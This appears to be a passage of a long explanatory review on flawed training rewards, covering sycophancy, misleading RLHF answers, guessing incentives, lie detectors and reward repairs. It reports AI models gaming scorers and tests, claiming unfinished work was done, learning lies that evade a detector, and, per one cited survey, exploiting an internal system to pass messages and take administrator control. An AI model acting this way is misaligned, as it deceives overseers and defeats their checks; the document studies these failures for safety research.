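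This episode comes closer than the Search Arena votes to showing that ratings produced a behaviour, because the model changed when OpenAI changed its training. But it was not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

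Researchers can separate the stages of training more cleanly when a developer publishes the model at each one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 published versions from five families of models. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, showed little tendency to drop an answer when the user objected. Every version trained further, on example answers or on preferences between answers, dropped answers under objection. When the user's objection named a different answer, most of these later models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

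This shows that training after the first stage teaches models to back down, but the ratings may not be the cause. Later training also includes imitating example answers, and a model could learn the habit from examples in which an assistant apologises and changes its mind. Sycophancy may also have more than one source. Yao and colleagues note that early measurements had found it in models before any training on preferences, and their own results separate two sycophantic behaviours with different origins.

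### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that training on human approval can make a model misleading. They compared the same models before and after RLHF on two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently.

In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), a question and two answers. It had to choose an answer and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already decided which answer was correct. In the programming task, a model had to write a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests. There were 34 tests on average.

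Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they watched how people checked programs and found that most wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the set. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another.

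Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to check answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. The checkers had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments. They judged the answers differently after RLHF, even though the models were correct about as often as before.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval, in points | Checkers' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
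|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after, so changes in the model's accuracy don't affect it. In the first row, people ended up making more mistakes than they would have by choosing between the two answers at random.

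Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it (558 seconds against 540). The effect wasn't due to a few gullible people either, since between 71% and 90% of participants, depending on the set-up, made more errors after RLHF.

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or irrelevant. In one, it began by defending answer A and finished by defending B. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more persuasive. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so even someone who checked the quotation could be misled. WebGPT's developers had worried about similar selective quoting.

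The programs also became harder to read, so people had to rely more on running their own tests, which the incorrect programs had become good at passing. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before, but it passed every test that the person checking it had written.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model with correctness as the reward. It gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the approval-based rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

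The model could have produced these results without trying to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour unintended because the developers did not aim for it. Their experiment measured only the model's answers and the raters' verdicts, not the model's intent. They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had spotted flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

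The experiment was limited to two kinds of task and to models of about 7 billion parameters that are now old. The programming reward imitated human checking but did not come from human ratings. People gave only yes-or-no verdicts with a level of confidence, and they had too little time to read the whole passage carefully. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more skilled people, or the same people given an hour, would have been misled as often.

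### Why a rater prefers the wrong answer

A bad rating can have several causes. A useful way to separate them is to ask what would have changed the rater's mind.

Some raters don't know enough to judge an answer. An evaluator using Dunn's strictest check could look for more sources and still have no good way to reject the claim about precognition. Nakano and colleagues note that checking an answer often takes expertise, even with a search engine. An expert's opinion would help such a rater much more than extra time.

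Lack of time is a more likely explanation for the errors in the reading task, where people without a time limit had already worked out the right answers. But it doesn't fully explain the flaw in the reward, because people with no time limit made the judgements of arguments that trained one of the reward models, and the policy still learned to mislead.

Even a rater with plenty of time and expertise may lack the information needed to judge a model's behavior. WebGPT's raters saw the passages the model had quoted but could not tell from them what it had left out. A ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up to advice about a quarrel with a friend doesn't yet know how the advice will turn out. Another camera angle would have shown raters that the simulated robot hand only looked as if it was grasping an object.

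Finally, the rater may want something other than the truth. A user may know that praise for a business plan is exaggerated and press thumbs-up anyway. More information would not change that rating, because the user was not judging accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues treat the votes they study as preferences of the person who asked, not as judgments of which answer was correct.

The evidence often doesn't show why raters chose an answer. Someone who votes for an answer with irrelevant citations may not have had time to open the links, may have opened them without understanding the subject, or may like answers that look well researched. Developers would need to know the reason, because expert raters can correct a layman's mistakes but may enjoy being agreed with as much as anyone else.

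Some bad ratings result from what developers ask raters to judge, not from rater error. A WebGPT rater who preferred a well-sourced falsehood to an unsourced truth was following the instructions. Better raters would only follow those instructions more consistently.

### When ratings made answers more truthful

Models trained with human feedback have also given more truthful answers. InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, the best version of WebGPT gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. Every version of WebGPT beat every version of GPT-3 on both measures, though even the best version fell short of human performance.

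When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 mentioned seven years of bad luck. WebGPT left that out and replied that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you. Nakano and colleagues credit such improvements to WebGPT's incentive to prefer reliable sources, which came partly from Bing's filtering and partly from the instructions to raters. The company in the websites example hoped its reward would have this effect on a weak model. The incentive didn't always work. When asked whether wishing for something can make it happen, WebGPT quoted an unreliable source and said that it can.

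The ratings don't account for all of the improvement, because WebGPT had a browser and GPT-3 did not. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 69.5% when Nakano and colleagues gave it the answers of a WebGPT model trained to imitate the demonstrations. The developers used ratings to decide how long to train that model and how random its answers should be, but they never trained it to earn high ones. Much of the gain may therefore have come from web access and examples of how to use it.

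Still, users' votes seem to carry some information about accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues compared a Gemini model with and without web search in an ordinary chat setting, and removed the citations so that they couldn't sway users. Users had no clear preference overall, but on questions that asked for a fact, they preferred the answers from the model with search. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, human verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with correctness, which made approval a weak but still useful guide.

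These results are compatible with the evidence that ratings can mislead. Rewarding approval can improve a model's answers when people can recognise the better one, as most adults can with the broken mirror. This is much harder when the question is about a 5,000-token passage that the rater has three minutes to read, and in that case the model gained more from arguing well than from being right.

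## When a program or test gives the reward

For some tasks, a program can grade the model's output, so the reward doesn't depend on a rater's impressions. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with a known solution. In coding, it runs unit tests, which are short checks that the code returns the expected output for a given input. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

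Using a program to give the reward may appeal to a laboratory partly because it takes less time than human rating. WebGPT's raters spent roughly 3,600 hours on comparisons, at ten minutes each. A program can run a set of unit tests in seconds, repeat them for every attempt in training, and return the same result for the same code each time. Confident prose and links don't affect that result. Wen and colleagues' model also misled people far less when they rewarded it for correctness instead of approval.

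### What the tests leave out

Passing a test is only a proxy for doing the task. Suppose a company wants a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests but wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. A program that only lists the three tested years and their expected answers also passes. Both get a reward of 1, the same as a correct program, so training reinforces all three programs equally.

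The divisibility rule is an ordinary mistake that the tests missed, and adding a test for 1900 would catch it. The list is an exploit, and a model that can see the new test can add 1900 to the list. The developers would therefore have to hide some of the tests as well as write better ones.

A program also can't correct errors in its answer key. Suppose the company in the websites example replaces its raters with a program that compares each answer with a key compiled from the credible websites. The model would no longer gain anything from irrelevant links or a polished style. But the program would still mark the sites' 60 false answers as right, and it would always reject the true answers to those questions, which a rater might occasionally accept by accident.

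### Guessing when a wrong answer costs nothing

A test with a perfect answer key can still reward the wrong behaviour. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A student who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of getting a question right would average 0.2 points by guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

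The rule also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets six of them right. The second model scores higher, by 76 points to 70, although it gave 24 wrong answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. The question states a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

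p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
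| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) With a penalty of 1, the guesser's score drops to 52, below the 70 scored by the model that admits ignorance.

The rule is mathematically the same as giving "I don't know" a partial reward. If we add the penalty to every score and rescale so that a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. The partial reward of 0.3 that the company considered therefore corresponds to a threshold of 30%.

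Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores higher under some penalties and a bold one under others, so nobody can say which is better. If it is stated, a single model could adjust how readily it answers and score best at every threshold.

### What the guessing argument establishes

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" get the same reward, a model gets more reward on average by guessing. The proof of this is short and hard to dispute, but it is less certain that this explains why current models still make things up.

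Kalai and colleagues begin with the stage before any reward, when a model learns to predict text. They argue that the model will make false statements even if every sentence in that text is true, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know a birthday, but it often doesn't, and they blame this on how the field scores models.

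The evidence in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is a review of ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but probably less than it gives a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Four of the ten use a language model as the grader, which occasionally marks a confident wrong answer as correct.

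The weakest part of this argument is that a benchmark score is not a training reward. Developers may choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores, which would favour guessing even if no benchmark were used in training. They may also train on questions scored the same way. Both are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much either contributes. It notes that models' confidence often matches their accuracy before reinforcement learning and less often afterwards, as with GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. We would expect this if training rewarded overconfidence, but other parts of the training could have the same effect.

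The survey *AI Deception* (2025) instead attributes hallucinations to a lack of capability and recommends better data, architectures and training methods. Some cases fit that description. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while a related model that reasons step by step counted correctly. Penalizing wrong answers would not have taught the weaker model to count. A lack of ability explains why a model doesn't know something, but the scoring may explain why it answers anyway.

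A training experiment supports the view that scoring matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) took training in which a program checks the answers and added a reward for "I don't know." Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models, but the developers still had to decide how much accuracy to give up.

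Better search would not remove the problem for the company in the websites example. Kalai and colleagues note that a model still has an incentive to guess whenever a search finds no confident answer. They also acknowledge that grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" is crude. A wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose lose the same number of points, and a biography with 30 true statements and two false ones does not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

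If the designers want a model to admit ignorance, a training reward that scores doing so no higher than a falsehood is outer misaligned. The cause of a deployed model's guess has to be established separately. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, despite the plain instruction and with no score at stake. It may have learned to guess from its training rewards, or it may never have learned to stop guessing.

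### Models that exploit the scoring

Guessing exploits a scoring rule that works as written, but coding models can also interfere with the scoring program. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, saw this repeatedly when it gave models long programming and research tasks. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed the tests, altered the scoring code or found the stored answer the scorer would check their work against. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. It submitted code that returned the answer the scorer had already calculated, and it interfered with the timing so that the program appeared to take almost no time.

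METR found that an early version of o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of METR's tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run. The model could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder than those in HCAST.

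These figures are probably too low. When METR compared its two detection methods on an older model, each missed cases that the other caught. It is also somewhat unclear what to count. In one task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist, and METR still counted the attempts.

Unlike the agent that played CoastRunners, which had no concept of a race, o3 could often tell that its plan was not what the user wanted. When METR asked whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times, although on some other tasks it reliably defended what it had done.

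METR then added instructions to a task and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to exploit the scoring. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to exploit the scoring |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
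| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

METR ran each version only 20 times, so these differences could easily be chance. It is more telling that o3 planned an exploit in at least 14 of 20 runs under every instruction. METR adds that the Alzheimer's story was fairly obviously contrived, so o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had used an exploit like these. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

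### Cheating when there is no reward to win

The term "reward hacking" is slightly misleading here because, as METR notes in a footnote, o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. The same is true of nearly everything a deployed model does.

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and it deletes the failing tests instead. This happens outside training, so no reward is calculated. The model has disobeyed the programmer, but this alone doesn't reveal whether its training reward was wrong. Perhaps getting round tests earned full reward in training and the model kept the habit, which would be an outer failure. Or the training may have blocked every such trick, and the model learned a more general habit of reaching its target by any available means, which would be an inner failure.

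If the programmer had written only "make all the tests pass", deleting the tests would arguably have satisfied the request, and the fault would lie partly in its wording.

METR favours the first explanation. It infers that o3 learned to cheat in training for higher reward, and did the same in tests that presumably resembled the training. Rogero gives evidence that training can reward such behaviour. He quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, in which they decided to make a check always succeed. He also reports that OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system for over two months in 2026, first to pass messages to one another and later to take administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only after a crash in early July. It removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Rogero argues that training had already reinforced the exploits.

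A further experiment suggests that training can make a model favour the grader over the user. According to Rogero, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained o3 further on statements about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred. They then observed what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. O3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its training progressed. This supports METR's inference about o3 in general, but it can't establish what caused any particular exploit.

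### An ability that depends on how cheating counts

Exploits also make it harder to measure what a model can do. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. A two-hour horizon, for example, means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

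METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

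None of the three methods is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

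METR's definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the test and using strategies that the task forbids. A single cheating rate therefore combines two problems that need different fixes. A bug makes the score a wrong measure of the task, but a model can break an instruction by using a forbidden strategy even when the scorer works perfectly.

According to Rogero, Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known solution instead of working one out. Looking up an existing fix is usually sensible for a programmer at work. The score was clearly wrong as a measure of problem-solving, but the model disobeyed instructions only if the task ruled out looking things up.

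Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero reports that Cursor found they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of tests for such exploits, gave a similar result except for Anthropic's Claude models, while SpecBench, another such set, gave the opposite. Differences in task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement, since models that behave well on standard tests may cheat on harder versions. Rogero does find that the exploits have become more sophisticated.

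### Whether the habit spreads

Bypassing a unit test does little harm in itself, but a model rewarded for it might learn to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Anthropic looked for other misconduct in models that had learned to exploit their graders during reinforcement learning. According to Rogero's summary, learning the exploits drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

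The exploits earned reward even though the model had not honestly passed the test, so the reward was wrong in those cases. Nothing in Rogero's account suggests that the graders also rewarded sabotage. If they didn't, the exploits were an outer alignment failure and their spread into sabotage was a failure of generalisation, which would show that one training run can produce both.

Telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, reduced the spread. Exploits still earn reward, but the model is now following instructions when it uses them. Without that permission, the same reward reinforces doing something the model has reason to think its developers don't want.

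This would make sense if what a model learns from a reward depends partly on what the rewarded act implies about how to behave. An actor who plays a thief because the script says so has less reason to become dishonest than a cashier who gets away with stealing. But researchers don't yet understand well why the method works. Rogero notes that later work found gaps in it and that Anthropic's researchers recommended it only alongside other defences. The method also leaves the faulty test in place, so the model still learns the exploit.

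### Tasks that a program cannot check

Much useful work can't be graded by a program, which can check whether code runs but not whether a research report is thorough or a design is sensible. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has used AI models for long projects of this kind. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he argues that the models often try to look successful at the expense of doing the work.

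His observations come mainly from Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since followed with newer models. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 often skipped the harder parts and then claimed it had finished. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. One model ran a script to set up new machines, got error messages showing that the script had failed, and reported that the task was done. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

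A program can pass its tests even when the requested work is unfinished. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running its operations. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

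Having another model review the work helped, but the reviewing models sometimes accepted the misleading reports as accurate. They did better when their instructions specified exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

Greenblatt is more tentative about the explanation. He speculates that the models have a fairly general tendency towards "apparent-success-seeking", made up mostly of habits that scored well in training. He doesn't think they have a coherent hidden goal or are deliberately sabotaging the work. He expects the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. A model that loses marks for visible failures but not for unmentioned omissions will learn to leave out whatever it might get wrong.

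Some of this behaviour may have other causes. Greenblatt says that in many of his examples he can't fully separate misalignment from a lack of ability. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text, perhaps because being cut off had reduced its reward in training. His projects were unusually long and difficult, and he expects fewer problems in ordinary programming under close supervision. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less.

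Greenblatt's observations have some independent support. Rogero reports that Transluce, a research group, examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found high rates of overselling and of attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. This makes it less likely that Greenblatt's experience was limited to his own projects, but it doesn't test his explanation for the behavior.

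Greenblatt had told the models to finish the work and be thorough, so they clearly broke instructions in these cases. He hypothesizes that the training reward was also wrong. Someone with access to the training records could test this by checking whether polished but incomplete work had earned high rewards. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the problem would remain if the rewards were perfect.

He gave about a 70% chance that the specific problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer may be almost as hard as producing one.

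## Ways to repair the reward, and what each leaves unfixed

Most proposed repairs correct only part of a flawed reward. In the websites example, the reward can differ from the truth because reliable sites are sometimes wrong, raters sometimes trust unreliable sites, and a cited page may not support the claim. Fixing one of these problems can leave the other two in place. Some repairs also add a new grader, which the system can learn to exploit.

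### Checking that sources support claims

The most direct repair is to check every citation. The grader splits an answer into claims, opens the page cited for each one, and looks for a passage that states the claim. Claims without such a passage receive no reward.

Liu and colleagues' audit and Miroyan and colleagues' study showed that both people and language models can do this checking, but neither team trained a model on the results. Once the check becomes part of the reward, training also favours whatever the checker misses. If the checker has an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing each unsupported answer, and a model writes 64 such answers to a question, there is a 73% chance that at least one will pass.

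An accurate checker catches citations that don't support the model's claim, but it misses errors in the cited page itself. It also misses selective citation, where a model quotes the one page in ten that supports its claim. To catch that, the grader would have to search for contrary evidence, which is far more work than opening a link.

### Helping the judge

Another approach is to give the judge help from other models. In debate, two models argue for different answers and the judge rewards the more convincing one. With critiques, a second model points out flaws in an answer before the rater scores it. Both methods rely on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) groups debate with other methods that split a task into ever smaller parts until a person can judge each one directly.

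In a debate, an opponent could show a hurried rater that a cited page doesn't support the claim, quote the nine pages that the first model left out, or explain why a plain specialist page is more reliable than a polished general one. Debate might therefore help with all three gaps, but whether it helps with the first depends on what the rater is willing to accept. If the company tells raters to reward whatever the credible sites support, they must still choose the false answer on the 60 questions, however good the opposing argument is.

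Judges may also be misled. Greenblatt's reviewing models sometimes believed misleading reports, and in Wen and colleagues' reading task, training a model on people's judgements of its arguments made people accept more wrong answers. Nobody argued the other side in that task, so the experiment doesn't show that debate would fail. But training on debates rewards winning them, which could make a model better at defending false answers as well as true ones. Debate improves the reward only if this training helps the side defending the true answer more than it helps the opponent.

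### Treating the reward as evidence about the goal

A reward is also evidence of what its designers wanted. In inverse reward design, the system does not simply maximise the stated reward. It works out which goals would have led sensible designers to choose that reward for the situations they had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | goal) × P(goal)

In one version of the websites example, the company trains the system only on the 940 questions that the sites get right. Suppose the system considers two goals the company might have, true answers and agreement with the sites, and initially gives true answers a probability of 90%. On those 940 questions, a reward for matching the sites serves both goals equally well, so the probability stays at 90%. When a user asks one of the other 60 questions, the system should therefore give the answer it believes or say that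 it is unsure what the company wants.

The method can backfire if the 60 questions are in the training set, because rewarding the sites' answers is then a poor choice for a company that wants the truth. Suppose the system starts with a 90% probability that the company wants truth and a 10% probability that it wants agreement with the sites. If a company that wanted agreement would be 20 times as likely to choose this reward, the probability that the company wants truth falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 20), or about 31%. The system would then conclude that the company probably wants the false answers. It could avoid this mistake if it took into account that the company chose the reward only because nobody could score truth directly.

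Inverse reward design is better suited to situations the designers never considered than to errors they overlooked. The system also needs a list of possible goals that includes the right one, and a sensible starting probability for each. The weak model gains little, because knowing that the company wants the truth doesn't help it determine what is true.

### Working out what the rater believed

Ratings may also be evidence of what a rater values, even when the rater misunderstood what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) revisits the simulated robot hand that hovered in front of an object and seemed to grasp it. If the designers know that the rater believed the hand had grasped the object, they can attribute the good rating to grasping and reward actual grasping from then on.

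An earlier paper by Lang and others treated a belief as a set of probabilities over everything that might have happened in the system's surroundings. Lang and Forré think that people are more likely to reason about a few general features, such as whether the hand is holding something. They assume that a rater gives each feature a fixed value and adds the values up:

rating = sum of (how far the rater believes each feature is present × its value)

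true worth = sum of (how far each feature is actually present × its value)

The two lines use the same values, so if the designers know what the raters believed, they can work out those values from the ratings and then calculate the true worth of any output.

Suppose raters care about two features, whether the cited page supports the claim (worth s) and whether it looks respectable (worth l). They give 1 to a supported answer with a respectable link, but also to an answer whose respectable link is irrelevant, because they didn't open it. Anyone who took the second rating at face value would conclude that l = 1 and s = 0, and would start rewarding respectable links whether or not they support the claim.

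The raters believed that both answers had support, so both ratings give the same equation, s + l = 1. The equation fits raters who care only about support and raters who care only about appearances equally well. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what the ratings leave undecided. A third rating can remove it. If the raters give 0 to an answer whose respectable link is plainly off the subject, then l = 0 and s = 1, and the irrelevant link they missed earlier had no value.

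Lang and Forré prove a general version of this result. The ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that raters believe they have seen. Prior knowledge can also remove it. In one of their examples, a hand presses a button in a two-by-two grid, but the evaluator sees the grid only from below and can't tell which row the hand is in. The feedback still identifies the right reward if the designers know that only presses count and that the evaluator values a scene and its mirror image equally. Without the second assumption, the designers can't rule out a reward that favours pressing in one layout and penalises it in the mirror image, because the bonus and the penalty cancel out in the evaluator's expectations.

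This approach is theoretical and assumes a lot of knowledge. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a rater's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model of those beliefs is enough if it can express everything the true model can, and they tentatively propose building one from large general-purpose AI models.

The company could use this method to correct ratings from people who didn't notice that a link was irrelevant or who trusted the wrong site. It could also help where the sites are wrong, if the raters value truth and merely believe the sites. But someone would have to supply the actual features of each answer, including whether it is true, and for the 60 questions the strong model may be the only source of that information.

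### Lie detectors

If a model knows that its answer is false, a detector might find signs of this in its internal activity. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests what happens when such a detector influences the reward. A model trained this way might become honest, or it might learn to lie in ways the detector misses.

They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply denies it. Cundy and Gleave trained a simple detector on 5% of the examples, using the activity in the model's middle layer, and let it influence simulated raters' choices on the rest. The raters valued an undetected lie at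 2, the truth at 1, and a detected lie at −1.

These raters prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time, according to the formula that reward models use. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, but its formula gives 12%.) If the detector catches 70% of lies, the raters still choose the truth in about 70% of pairs. A model that lied indiscriminately would average a reward of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, well below the 1 it would get for telling the truth.

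Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several replies to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's replies were deceptive. By trying out replies, the model had found the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

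Another method, DPO, trains the model directly on the given pairs of replies, so the model never generates its own replies during training. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector in training | Deceptive replies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Many replies from the deceptive model in the middle row scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful replies, so a stricter threshold could still have caught them, though with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, and separate monitoring that isn't used in training.

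The experiment used simulated raters and small Llama models, which Meta had already trained to be honest. A reply counted as a lie if it contradicted the background text, which always contained the truth. Larger models may give detectors clearer signals, but they may also need fewer examples to learn which lies escape detection. A more powerful reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. Even with a good detector, the policy that maximizes this reward still lies whenever the lie will go undetected.

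A perfect lie detector would help with the company's strong model, which copies the websites and so gives 80 answers it doesn't believe. A large enough penalty on those answers would make the model return to its own answers, 980 of which were true. But the company needs labelled examples of true and false statements to build the detector. If it takes the labels from the websites, the detector may learn to recognise disagreement with the websites instead of lies.

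### Limiting optimisation pressure

Developers can also keep the same reward but optimize it less strongly. Cundy and Gleave tested this by varying the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to where it started. With a detector that caught roughly 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty reduced deception towards zero, but with penalties below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. At the weakest penalty, 0.001, every reply followed much the same template. It opened with a note about responding with caution, then referred vaguely to "initial reports". The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies.

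The penalty worked because it preserves the starting model's behavior, and that model was fairly honest. It also preserves the model's mistakes and slows any improvement. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a strong penalty is practical for the largest models, because developers now use ever weaker penalties when they train models to reason.

Stopping training early, before the true score starts to fall, has a similar effect. To know when to stop, a company has to measure the true score during training, for instance by having experts mark a sample of answers at each stage. In the websites example, stopping partway may not be the best choice for either model. If training moves the strong model towards the sites' answers at the same pace on every question, it gives steadily fewer true answers, and the company would do better not to train it at all. The weak model gives steadily more true answers,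 so its training should never be stopped early.

Developers can also train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. Suppose three reward models score an answer with an invented quotation at 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3, and a true answer at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages are equal, but the lowest scores are 0.3 and 0.5, so the true answer gets the higher reward. This protects against errors that the reward models don't share. If they all learned from raters who trust the same websites, they will all give high scores to answers that repeat those sites' false claims, and taking the lowest score won't help.

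None of these methods closes any of the three gaps. They only reduce how far training exploits them.

### Confessions

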